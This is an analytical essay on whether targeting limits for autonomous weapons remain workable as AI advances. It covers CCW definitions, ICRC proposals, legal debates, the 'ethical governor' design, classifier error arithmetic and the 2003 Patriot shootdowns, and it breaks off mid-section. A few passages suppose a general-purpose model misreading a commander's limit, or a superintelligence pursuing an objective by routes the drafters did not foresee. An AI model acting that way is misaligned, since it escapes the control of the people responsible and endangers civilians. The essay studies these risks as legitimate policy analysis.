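# Whether targeting limits on autonomous weapons can be kept as artificial intelligence and superintelligence advance

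## What a targeting limit is

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People still build it, switch it on and send it somewhere, and they give it a target profile, which is the sensor pattern or description that the weapon treats as a target. But nobody looks at the particular truck or radar it is about to hit and approves that strike. A targeting limit is any restriction on what, whom, where, when or in what circumstances such a weapon may attack. States have discussed such limits for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose meetings decide by consensus. In November 2026, the states gave an expert group two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees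 progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Some weapons that fit the description are decades old. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, names the American Aegis system at sea and the Patriot on land, both of which can shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision but without a human decision for each shot. Newer interest is in weapons that go out and search for targets. They appeal partly because they could operate where an enemy has degraded or cut communications, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The primer describes them as not yet in widespread development and adds that US policy does not prohibit them. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that armies already deploy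 them. These statements can both be true, since a few early deployments do not amount to widespread development.

### Where the definition draws the line

Every attack is the last step in a sequence that soldiers call the kill chain. CNAS (2021), an American defence think tank, lists the steps that the US military has automated: finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the munition over the last stretch. The military eventually fielded systems that automated all of these steps together. The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on identification, selection and attack, so a machine may do much of the remaining work without being an autonomous weapon.

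A remotely piloted drone may take off, navigate and keep its camera on a vehicle by itself, but a pilot on the ground picks the vehicle and fires. A homing missile steers itself towards a target that a pilot has already identified. An earlier edition of the Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that US policy classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous because they engage only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. Decision-support software proposes targets, but a person formally decides on the attack, even if they spend little time on it. These systems can differ only slightly from autonomous weapons. For example, a drone that recognises vehicles for its pilot may need only a software change to fire on them without the pilot's command.

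The most recent agreed wording is in paragraph 25 of the report that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopted in September 2026. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes its core: a weapon falls under the paragraph if it is capable of finding, choosing and attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without any action by its operator. Shortly before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read his understanding of the paragraph into the record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter; the group had considered proposals to include such criteria and had not adopted them. A manufacturer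 therefore cannot take a drone outside the definition by marketing it as a surveillance aircraft if the drone can find and kill on its own.

In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which keeps some weapons out of the definition. It means a group determined by the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that itself determines what to engage within a category remains inside the definition. For example, if reconnaissance finds a column of twelve armoured vehicles and a commander sends munitions against that column, people have chosen the group. If the commander instead orders an attack on any air-defence radar that starts transmitting within a certain area, people have chosen only a category, and the weapon selects which radars to strike.

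This is stricter than some earlier usage. Schmitt in 2013 counted weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage "specific targets or categories of targets" selected by an operator, and on that wording the radar-hunting weapon might be semi-autonomous. However, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft from the expert group, did not exclude a system from the definition just because an operator set the parameters of its targets. A limit by type of target describes a category of targets, so under the stricter definition a weapon with such a limit can still be autonomous.

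Lundgren and Wood think the 2026 wording is far too broad. They argue that an interceptor that engages only missiles is still capable of causing deaths when debris falls on an inhabited area. The similar American definition covers anti-radiation missiles and even landmines. But a narrow definition also causes problems, as their British example shows. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A government that defines the term by a level of intelligence not yet reached can accept any limit on such weapons without giving up any weapon it has.

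The broad, capability-based wording looks like the better choice for a question about the future of AI, since it doesn't need rewriting when the software improves. In den Bosch told delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the characterisation "seeks to withstand the test of time". Its breadth does little harm as long as it only defines which weapons the rules cover. If states banned every weapon it covers, they would have to give up their ships' missile defences, and they would not agree to that. For now the paragraph is not binding. Turkey's delegation recorded its understanding that the characterisation is descriptive and that the report creates no new legal obligations.

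### The kinds of limit

In 2023 the same expert group concluded that states should limit the types of target these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's summary, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The list below adds the other restrictions a commander might impose and illustrates each with an invented order.

- Type of target: attack warships of a named class and nothing else.
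- Place and time: attack only inside a marked rectangle of sea, and only for forty minutes after launch.
- Situation: attack only where no civilians are present.
- Number of attacks: strike at most twice, then disarm.
- Human approval or abort: wait for an operator to confirm the strike, or break off when an operator sends the order to stop.

The last entry covers two different arrangements. In one, an operator must confirm every strike, which in effect switches off the weapon's autonomy for that mission. In the other, the weapon acts autonomously but the operator can abort, which protects people only if the operator notices the mistake in time and the signal reaches the weapon.

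An operation will usually combine several of these limits. According to the Research Service, US policy calls for engagements to finish within a timeframe consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and a system that cannot do this should terminate the engagement or seek further input from its operator. This combines a time limit with a requirement for human approval. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks for limits by type of target that would apply in every operation, including a ban on target profiles that represent people.

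Some kinds of limit are harder for a weapon to apply than others. It can apply a limit of time, number or place with a clock, a counter or a reliable position fix. A limit by type of target requires a sensor and software that can tell one object from another. A limit that requires the absence of civilians is harder still, because the weapon would have to establish that none are present, including inside buildings and vehicles that its sensors cannot see into. In many cases a commander will have to judge this before launch and hope that it stays true.

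Supporters of these weapons rely on limits as much as critics do. Schmitt, who opposed a ban, offered a reassurance that depends on how good those limits are. He wrote that no country was contemplating machines that would hunt without "restrictive engagement parameters", and that the weapons then foreseen would attack only targets that met predetermined criteria, inside an area that human operators had set.

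### The law that the limits serve

Armies already operate under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, and most proposed limits are meant to keep autonomous weapons within it. Four of its rules recur in the debate.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. It is customary law, so it binds even states that have not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that spells out the rule.

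Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The law may permit an attack on a tank in an empty field but forbid one on the same tank beside a crowded clinic, even though the tank may look identical to a sensor in both places. NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on artificial intelligence, held that a human commander remains responsible for weighing advantage against harm, although engineers can and should design weapons to carry out the commander's directions on proportionality.

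Precautions in attack are the duties of the people who plan and decide on a strike. These people must do what is feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm to civilians would be excessive. An autonomous weapon lengthens the time between the decision and the strike, and the facts can change during that time.

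A person who has surrendered, been captured, or been incapacitated by wounds or sickness is hors de combat (French for "out of the fight"), and attacking them is unlawful. They may still be wearing the same uniform, so only their behaviour or physical condition shows that they are now protected.

Schmitt's article adds a distinction between weapons and their use, which he complained was blurred in a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic calling for a ban. A weapon can be unlawful in itself, as biological weapons are, even against enemy soldiers. Soldiers can also use a lawful weapon unlawfully, for example by shooting a civilian with a rifle. His main illustration is the Scud, the inaccurate missile that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. It could be used lawfully against troops in open desert, but its use against cities was plainly unlawful because it could not reliably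 hit the military objectives inside them.

Applying this to autonomy, Schmitt argues that a weapon unable to tell a soldier from a civilian could still lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert, or warships far from any shipping route, because there would be no civilians to confuse with the target. Using it on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful. The argument seems right as an answer to the claim that autonomy alone makes a weapon illegal. But it leaves the protection of civilians to limits on place and situation, because the weapon cannot recognize them. If a family drives into the marked square, or the weapon drifts out of it, the weapon has no way to avoid attacking civilians. Schmitt also argued that a ban was premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage, which is less convincing now.

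### Three levels of AI

Autonomy and intelligence are separate properties. Lundgren and Wood observe that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers purely mechanical weapons as well as those with the most sophisticated software. The level of AI still matters because it affects which limits a weapon can apply and how it might break them.

Most software relevant to today's weapons is narrow. It compares data from a camera, radar or infrared sensor with a target profile and returns a label or a score. Some weapons need even less. A ship's close-in gun, for example, can engage missiles automatically based on parameters such as speed and altitude. Narrow software cannot interpret an order or reason about its purpose, and its typical failure is a recognition error.

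General-purpose AI models, the kind behind current chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text, images and computer code, and can take on tasks they were not specifically trained for. A military staff could use one to summarise intelligence, propose targets or draft a plan, and in principle could give it a limit in ordinary language. The model might then misinterpret the limit, or apply it in a way the commander never meant. Within a few years, such models have gone from completing short passages of text to writing working software and carrying out tasks with many steps. The pace of military AI is already part of the debate in Geneva. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) describes the expert group's March session as taking place amid "rapidly advancing" AI. Austria's delegate told a September meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that technological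 advances in autonomous weapons and their accelerating adoption left "no more time to dwell".

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and research. No developer has demonstrated such a system. It could affect targeting limits even if it were not built into a weapon, because it could plan a campaign in which simple weapons do the killing. It could also reach an objective in ways that the people who drafted a limit had not foreseen.

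### What has to hold

At each of these levels, a limit on targets works only if all of the same conditions hold. Somebody must write it in terms that a machine can apply. The weapon must recognise the things the rule refers to, even in smoke and bad light and against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. It must then obey the rule, even when breaking it would serve the mission better. People must be able to supervise the weapon and stop it. Engineers must be able to test beforehand that the limit works, and to demonstrate this to people who have reason to doubt it. Governments and companies must keep choosing the limit when it puts them at a disadvantage in a war. A rule that spares ambulances fails to protect them if the software mistakes an ambulance for a lorry, or if the ministry deletes the rule during the war.

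## Writing the limit as a rule a machine can apply

A weapon cannot apply an order such as "spare the ambulances" until somebody turns it into something sensors can measure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (2026) lists what sensors can measure: heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. Engineers build a target profile from measurements like these. The profile for one type of tank might combine an outline, an infrared signature and a range of speeds. The finished rule might be to fire if the match scores above 0.9, the object is inside the marked square, and the time is before 14:40.

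Such a rule replaces the legal category "military objective" with a kind of object, such as "tank", and then replaces "tank" with a pattern for the machine to match. Sensors and software can make mistakes in matching the pattern, but the first replacement can fail even with perfect sensors, because the law does not define its categories by how things look.

### From emblems to combatants

The easiest limits to write forbid firing on a red cross emblem or on listed coordinates. To follow the coordinate rule, the weapon needs a position fix and a list. The emblem is a standard mark designed to show protection, so an object's appearance is a close guide to its legal status. Both rules can still give the wrong result. A field hospital that opened yesterday may not be on the list, and an enemy may paint a red cross on an ammunition store. In the second case, though, the weapon only fails to attack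 a lawful target.

The rule "Attack only tanks, radars and warships" is harder to apply, because the weapon must find things as well as avoid them. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, calls this "a simple object recognition exercise" in most wars between regular armies. He points to missiles that home in on radio emissions, anti-tank weapons that find armour by radar, and interceptors that use the speed and heading of an incoming aircraft. However, the signals these weapons use may also match objects the rule doesn't allow them to attack. Civilian radars also transmit, and some anti-tank weapons detect acoustic or seismic signatures that farm and construction machinery can also produce. Better sensors can reduce this overlap, since a tank and an excavator differ in ways that a machine can measure.

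A machine might be able to apply a rule to attack only armed persons by recognising the shape of a rifle, but carrying a rifle does not make someone a lawful target. Wood notes that civilians in failed states and civil wars may need to carry arms, and may look just like the fighters. Army medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. An unarmed person can also be a lawful target while acting as a lookout or directing mortar fire by phone. For civil wars and conflicts in failed states, Wood suggests a narrower rule based on behaviour, which treats everybody as a civilian unless they are, for example, pointing a weapon at friendly troops or at protected people. This rule excludes many lawful targets, but it relies on behaviour that a camera could in principle record.

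"Attack only combatants" is the hardest of the four. Uniforms help where armies wear them, but chaplains, medics and wounded soldiers wear them too. Where fighters have no uniform, a person's status may depend on why they act. The ICRC's position paper gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them, but if he means to help the other side, he is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack him for as long as he does so.

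A perfect recording of the theft could be identical in both cases, so a physical description can't settle legal status here. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce such assessments to formulae or numerical values in a target profile. Wood answers that human soldiers can't see intentions either, and must often hold their fire until someone acts violently. He is right about that, but it supports only the narrower rule about behaviour and doesn't give engineers a way to write "combatants only".

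### The Red Cross's two provisions

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed two additions to the expert group's draft that would confine autonomous weapons to targeting rules like those for tanks and radars. Paragraph 35 bis would prohibit weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". Paragraph 36(b) bis would restrict the use of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves.

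The words about presence, proximity and contact follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine and cover simple devices that react to anyone who comes near. The words about profiles cover a drone that searches for a human outline, a uniform or a particular face. The ban would also apply if a unit loaded a profile of a person into a drone built to target vehicles, because the text refers to weapons "designed or used" in this way.

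The ICRC supports this ban partly because it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A person's status can change within seconds, through wounds or surrender, after the commander has launched the weapon. Using such weapons in swarms might amount to a denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC also worries that police forces might adopt the weapons outside war, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also acquire or modify them.

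Better AI would weaken the argument from battlefield violations if machines became good at recognising wounded and surrendering people. The worry about criminals and armed groups would remain and might grow, because a weapon that finds people more reliably is also more useful to them.

The restriction on objects follows from how the law defines a military objective. An object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by nature. A hill may qualify by location, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross by purpose, and a hotel by use while troops are staying there. The hill, bridge and hotel are ordinarily civilian and become targets only for a while.

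The working paper illustrates the difficulty with a civilian bus that carries military personnel and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Suppose an army takes over a city bus at six in the morning to move soldiers to the front. At seven, the opposing commander launches a weapon with a profile of that model of bus, limited to one road and the next three hours. The bus's military use makes it a military objective, so a strike at ten past seven could be lawful. The soldiers get off at eight, and the driver returns to his normal route. At nine, the bus is full of commuters, but its outline, heat and colour are unchanged. The weapon correctly matches the bus to the profile and strikes it within the set limits, killing people whom the law protects.

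The commander could have written a better limit. A fifteen-minute mission would have left much less time for the bus's use to change, and requiring an operator's approval would have given a person a chance to notice the commuters. With a tank, the commander doesn't need to guess how long the description will stay true, because a tank doesn't switch to civilian use between seven and nine.

This stability has exceptions. An old tank displayed outside a museum matches the target outline but contributes to no one's military action. A tank that the commander's own side captured last week also matches it. The ICRC's position paper claims only that the military contribution of objects such as tanks varies less and depends less on context. A rule that names tanks therefore still needs limits on place and time.

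The restriction would also put militaries at a disadvantage. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for logistics, medical evacuation and rapid assaults. Under the ICRC's provision, an autonomous weapon could not attack a civilian pickup carrying assault troops, even if everybody agreed that the pickup was a lawful target. A person would have to select it, which is difficult when jamming has cut the link to the weapon. The working paper explicitly goes further than the existing law of war where necessary. Accepting this disadvantage seems reasonable to the extent that the alternative is a shape-based rule that cannot distinguish the assault troops' pickup from a farmer's.

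The ICRC says its restriction appeared in previous drafts, and cites among others the December 2025 text from the CCW GGE on LAWS. But that text would have restricted the weapons to "military objects", without the words "by nature". Under that wording, a government could argue that a bus full of soldiers is a military object for as long as they ride in it. The newer wording, which includes "by nature", would rule that argument out.

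States took up neither provision. The draft before them did contain restrictions on types of target and assurances that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch said in that statement, delivered on 1 September, that the prohibitions should also cover weapons that target people, but it was willing to leave this change to later negotiations. When the November review conference ended, the ICRC again asked for a ban on weapons that target people, Anews reported.

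### Machines that target machines

The idea behind the restriction on objects is older than the Geneva talks. In 2006 John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory, proposed that armed machines should target other machines and that people should decide whether to target people. An autonomous weapon would target the enemy's launcher or vehicle, and a person would decide whether to target the soldier operating it.

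This works well against an incoming missile or an unmanned vehicle. Lundgren and Wood regard weapons aimed only at platforms as less problematic and less urgent to regulate, particularly where the platforms may have nobody on board. As armies replace crewed vehicles with unmanned ones, Canning's rule could cover more of the fighting.

A crewed tank is a harder case, because the weapon's profile describes a vehicle, but three or four people are usually inside and destroying the tank will probably kill them. The law permits this, since the crew of a fighting tank are combatants. The ICRC's ban on targeting persons would permit it too, because the profile doesn't represent a person. So neither proposal prevents machines from killing people without a human decision about each strike. Both do remove the need for the weapon to determine each person's status, because anyone inside a fighting tank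 is nearly always a combatant. But they would do very little to satisfy someone who believes no machine should ever take a human life on its own.

If the crew stops the tank and climbs out with their hands raised to surrender, they are hors de combat. But the tank's outline and engine heat still match the profile, so the weapon strikes. Wood acknowledges in a note that surrendering crews and wounded people lying around vehicles present additional challenges, though he thinks engineers and commanders can overcome them.

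One possible solution is a veto that makes the weapon break off its attack if it detects anybody on foot close to the tank. The weapon would then need to recognise people, but only to spare them, and the ICRC's wording seems to allow this because the person does not trigger the attack. The enemy could exploit the veto by keeping a few infantrymen beside every tank. The weapon would then be unable to attack some lawful targets, which may be acceptable if the attacker has other ways to attack them. The veto also does not protect a crew that signals its surrender from inside the tank.

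### Building the law into the software

Another approach is to keep a wide range of targets and give the weapon software that checks each attack against the law. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, described the best-known design, the "ethical governor", in a 2009 technical report. The governor sits between the software that plans an attack and the weapon itself. In outline, it works like this:

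1. The planning software proposes an action, such as firing a missile at a vehicle, and the governor assembles what the sensors and the mission data indicate about the target.
2. The governor checks the proposal against a set of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the action would break any of them, the governor refuses.
3. It then looks for an obligation to fire, such as a mission order to destroy vehicles of this kind. If it finds none, it also refuses, even though no prohibition applies.
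4. It estimates the civilian harm and compares this with the military importance of the target. It can look for a different weapon or firing position that would do less damage.
5. If an acceptable option remains, the governor gives permission to fire. Otherwise it withholds permission.

The check for an obligation makes refusal the default. A system with prohibitions alone might fire on an object that nobody considered when writing the rules, because no prohibition would cover it. Arkin's governor would hold fire unless somebody had also given a reason to attack.

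Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, describe the governor as the most advanced prototype of what they call a maximally just system, one that reasons about the whole range of what is ethically permissible. It evaluates proposals using predicate logic and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Galliott and Scholz think such reasoning is prone to difficulty, especially when it must cover proportionality and rules of engagement, and that complex machine logic could itself introduce fatal errors where interests conflict.

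A more basic problem is that the facts that go into the logic can be wrong. If the mission data still label the bus as a troop transport at nine o'clock, the governor may find no prohibition, find an order to attack troop transports, and derive permission without any mistake in its reasoning. The estimate of civilian harm will also be wrong, since it will count the commuters as soldiers. Somebody, or some other program, must therefore still do much of the translation from legal category to description when supplying the labels.

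Galliott and Scholz propose something much smaller. People choose the target through the normal military process, and the weapon carries only a simple suppressor with a narrow set of hard-coded constraints. If the weapon unexpectedly detects a protected symbol, a protected location or a signal of surrender in the target area, it aborts. Their examples include a missile strike on a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. In *AI in Weapons*, the conference version of the article, they concede that the necessary recognition tasks "range from easy to more difficult", with a red cross among the easier things to identify and a person incapacitated by wounds among the harder.

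The word "unexpectedly" allows for cases where an enemy puts a red cross on a command post to protect it, which the law forbids as perfidy. If the strike's planners already know about the misuse and have decided to attack anyway, the emblem is not unexpected and the weapon does not abort. For the same reason, the suppressor cannot stop a commander who knowingly orders an attack on a real hospital.

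The proposal is attractive for ordinary guided weapons. A person has already picked a target, and the suppressor can only cancel the strike, so it would rarely make things worse for civilians. It offers much less protection in a weapon that finds its own targets. A list of forbidden targets leaves everything else open to attack, including most civilians, who carry no emblem. The ICRC's restriction instead lists what the weapon may attack and spares everything else, including things that nobody foresaw. An autonomous weapon could sensibly have both kinds of list, but the list of permitted targets would provide most of the protection.

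### Distinction as a duty of the attacker

Wood thinks the law does not require the rule inside the weapon to match the legal line between civilians and military targets as closely as possible, although the discussion so far has assumed that it should. He argues that the principle of distinction binds the people who fight, not their equipment. Nobody expects a rifle or a bomb to tell a soldier from a civilian. The attacker must direct the attack at a specific military objective, using means that can be directed at it and whose effects the attacker can limit. Whether an attack meets this test depends on where the attacker uses the weapon, as in Schmitt's argument about remote deserts and busy roads.

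Wood develops the argument with a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city. Besides the soldiers, five to ten civilians are usually inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and a few dozen people work in the office building next door. He assumes the target is important enough for up to twenty civilian deaths to be proportionate. The attacker has two weapons. A precision-guided bomb would kill everybody in the command centre, with a small risk to the people next door. A small armed drone recognises combat dress very reliably and carried weapons less reliably. It would kill all the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

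The natural objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone aims at her. Wood replies that neither the drone nor the commander has broken the law. The drone cannot, because it is not an agent and only executes a process. The commander sent it against a command centre, which is a military objective, with the same intention as if he had dropped the bomb. If the drone is unlawful because it cannot distinguish well enough, the bomb should be more so, since it cannot distinguish at all. Attackers must also choose feasible means that minimise civilian harm. Wood concludes that using the drone would be lawful, and that choosing the bomb instead would normally be illegal.

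The ICRC's position paper doesn't mention Wood, but it contains a reply to him. The ICRC agrees that the law binds people, and the December 2025 draft from the CCW talks also records that legal obligations do not fall on machines. But the ICRC disagrees about what counts as one attack. It treats each selection and engagement of a particular person or object by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. In its view, the commander must therefore be satisfied at activation that every possible strike will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it. On this view, the shot at the cleaner is an attack on a civilian, and the commander is responsible for it because he foresaw shots of this kind. The ICRC acknowledges that others define a single attack differently.

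Wood's general point holds up as well as Schmitt's did, but his treatment of the command centre is less convincing. Wood can call the building the target because the commander sent the drone there, but inside the building the drone's profile describes people in uniform and people who seem to be holding weapons. A commander who knows that this profile also matches people holding mops has chosen a description that includes some civilians. A commander who bombs the building makes no such choice about whom to shoot.

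The example also seems to conflict with a rule that Wood accepts. He grants in a note that a weapon guaranteed to kill all enemy combatants would be unlawful, because it would leave no survivors. He says such weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or need to be used in a way that meets the requirement by default, such as in a single strike. But the drone would have to fire many times, and he expects it to kill every soldier in the building. He doesn't mention any ability to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

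Still, if the attacker really has only these two weapons, forbidding the drone, as the ICRC proposes, could mean that up to ten civilians die instead of three to five. The ICRC could answer that real commanders usually have other choices, such as soldiers or a drone with a human operator, and that a rule for all wars should not depend on such a narrow case. That answer seems right for most situations but not all.

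The disagreement affects how much the written rule has to achieve. If Wood is right, a commander can make up for a crude profile by choosing the place and time carefully. If the ICRC is right, the profile and the limits on place and time must together exclude every unlawful strike the commander could reasonably foresee. That is very hard when the targets are people, or objects whose status depends on their use, which is why the ICRC would limit targets to things like tanks and radars.

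### Rules in ordinary language

More capable AI could let commanders state limits in ordinary language. A commander might tell a general-purpose model to "attack this bus only while it is carrying soldiers", and no engineer would have to translate the instruction into a shape for the weapon to recognize. If the model could watch the soldiers get on, follow the bus, and notice them getting off, it would handle the ICRC's example correctly. It could also apply rules about location or purpose that a shape cannot express. This would weaken one argument for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because that argument rests partly on how poorly target profiles track changes of use.

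The drawback is that the machine has to interpret the sentence. Is the bus "carrying soldiers" if two conscripts going home on leave are sitting among forty commuters, or if only the driver is in uniform? The commander may never have thought about it. If the weapon uses a fixed profile, a military lawyer can ask before launch what will trigger it, and engineers can test it on excavators and farm machinery. But when the weapon follows a sentence, part of the answer isn't settled until the model encounters the case. More detailed instructions would settle some of these questions but would also add more words to interpret. Human subordinates have to interpret orders too, though they share their commander's training and are answerable for what they do.

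This also makes the ICRC's demand for foresight harder to meet. In its position paper, the ICRC describes using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain as "tantamount to blind firing". A model that interprets orders sensibly most of the time might still fail that test if nobody could predict which unusual cases it would get wrong.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of language models in military decision-making, covers attacks on objects with both civilian and military functions as well as plain attacks on civilians. It stresses that such an object passes the legal test only if it contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A model that watches the bus closely might establish the contribution. To judge the advantage, it would also need to know where the soldiers are going and what the commander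 intends to do next.

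## Recognising targets, and how errors add up

A weapon must match its targeting limit to what its sensors pick up, whether the limit is a list of shapes or a sentence in plain English. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of systems that use imaging radar, divides target recognition into two stages. The software first searches a large scene for spots where a target might be (detection), then identifies the kind of object at each spot (classification).

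The classifier is usually a neural network. Engineers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. They don't specify which features identify a tank, so it may rely on any feature that happens to distinguish the pictures labelled as tanks from the rest, and the engineers may not know which one.

The classifier gives each object a score, and people choose the threshold above which the weapon attacks. A score of 0.93 for "tank" does not mean a 93% chance that the object is a tank, because that chance also depends on how many tanks are in the area, which the picture doesn't show.

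Raising the threshold lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection rate, which is the share of real targets that the weapon marks as targets. Suppose that at one setting the weapon marks 95 of every 100 tanks and 1 of every 100 civilian vehicles. At a stricter setting, it might mark only 60 of the tanks and 1 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles. The 40 tanks it misses could go on to attack soldiers on the weapon's side. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles has even more reason to want a low threshold, since one missed missile can sink the ship. An order to attack only tanks doesn't set the threshold, even though the threshold determines how much risk civilians bear to protect the attacker's own troops.

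### When real targets are rare

Let s be the detection rate, f the false alarm rate, and p the share of real targets among all the objects that the weapon sees. Out of everything it sees, the weapon attacks a fraction sp correctly and a fraction f(1 − p) by mistake. The share of attacked objects that are real targets is therefore:

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to a weapon that sees 1,000 vehicles and attacks every one it marks as military. The last row uses the stricter threshold from the example above.

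| Military vehicles among the 1,000 | s | f | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Share of strikes on military vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 19 | 9.8 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 19 | about 1 | 95% |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 475 | 5 | 99% |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 12 | about 1 | 92% |

In the first row, the weapon misidentifies only one civilian vehicle in a hundred, but a third of its strikes hit civilians. With 980 civilian vehicles on the road, even a small error rate produces many errors. The same arithmetic applies to the targets that decision-support systems propose, including the systems armies have used in Gaza and Iran.

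Limiting where a weapon is used can raise the ratio of military to civilian vehicles it strikes as much as a very large improvement in recognition would. The third row has the same software as the first, but half the vehicles on the road are military instead of one in fifty. For every civilian vehicle it strikes, the weapon strikes (s/f) × p/(1 − p) military ones. Recognition determines s/f, while p/(1 − p) depends on where and when people use the weapon. Moving from the first road to the second multiplies p/(1 − p) by 49. To get the same improvement from software alone, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000, and showing that they had done so would take many thousands of trials.

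This assumes that the false alarm rate is the same in both places, which may be too optimistic. Civilian vehicles near a front line are more likely to be muddy, draped in netting or driving in convoy, and so to resemble military ones. Even when the share of mistakes is low, their number depends on how many civilian objects the weapon scans, and a long mission over a large area will scan more of them than a short one.

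American weapon designers seem to have understood this decades ago. CNAS describes a naval mine called CAPTOR, fielded in 1979, that lay anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of an enemy submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Nearly everything it could attack was a real target, so it didn't need excellent recognition. LOCAAS, a small flying munition for hunting missile launchers, could search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew.

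Errors can also accumulate over repeated looks. If a weapon checks each vehicle ten times, fires at the first match, and makes independent mistakes at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per look, its false alarm rate per vehicle is about 1 in 100. Engineers can lower that rate by requiring a match on several looks before the weapon fires. But in practice the mistakes won't be independent. A network that mistakes a certain combine harvester for a howitzer will probably do so again in the next frame, and so will every other weapon with the same software.

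People also misidentify targets. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those misidentifications. A weapon with a 1% false alarm rate might well do better than a tired crew, but the two have to be compared in the same place and on the same number of vehicles.

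### The Patriot in 2003

Targets for American Patriot batteries were very rare during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal, which should have corrected the mistake, was probably not working. The battery's crew had very little time and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

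In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 2003, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With some sixty batteries deployed, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could occur. CNAS points out that operators can switch the Patriot back to human control, and that this matters most when friendly aircraft share the sky. Friendly aircraft were in the sky in 2003, and the operators didn't catch the error.

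### Why test scores fall in the field

Engineers usually get the formula's values for s and f from tests. These values are reliable only if the battlefield resembles the test, and recent research suggests that fairly ordinary differences between the two can invalidate them.

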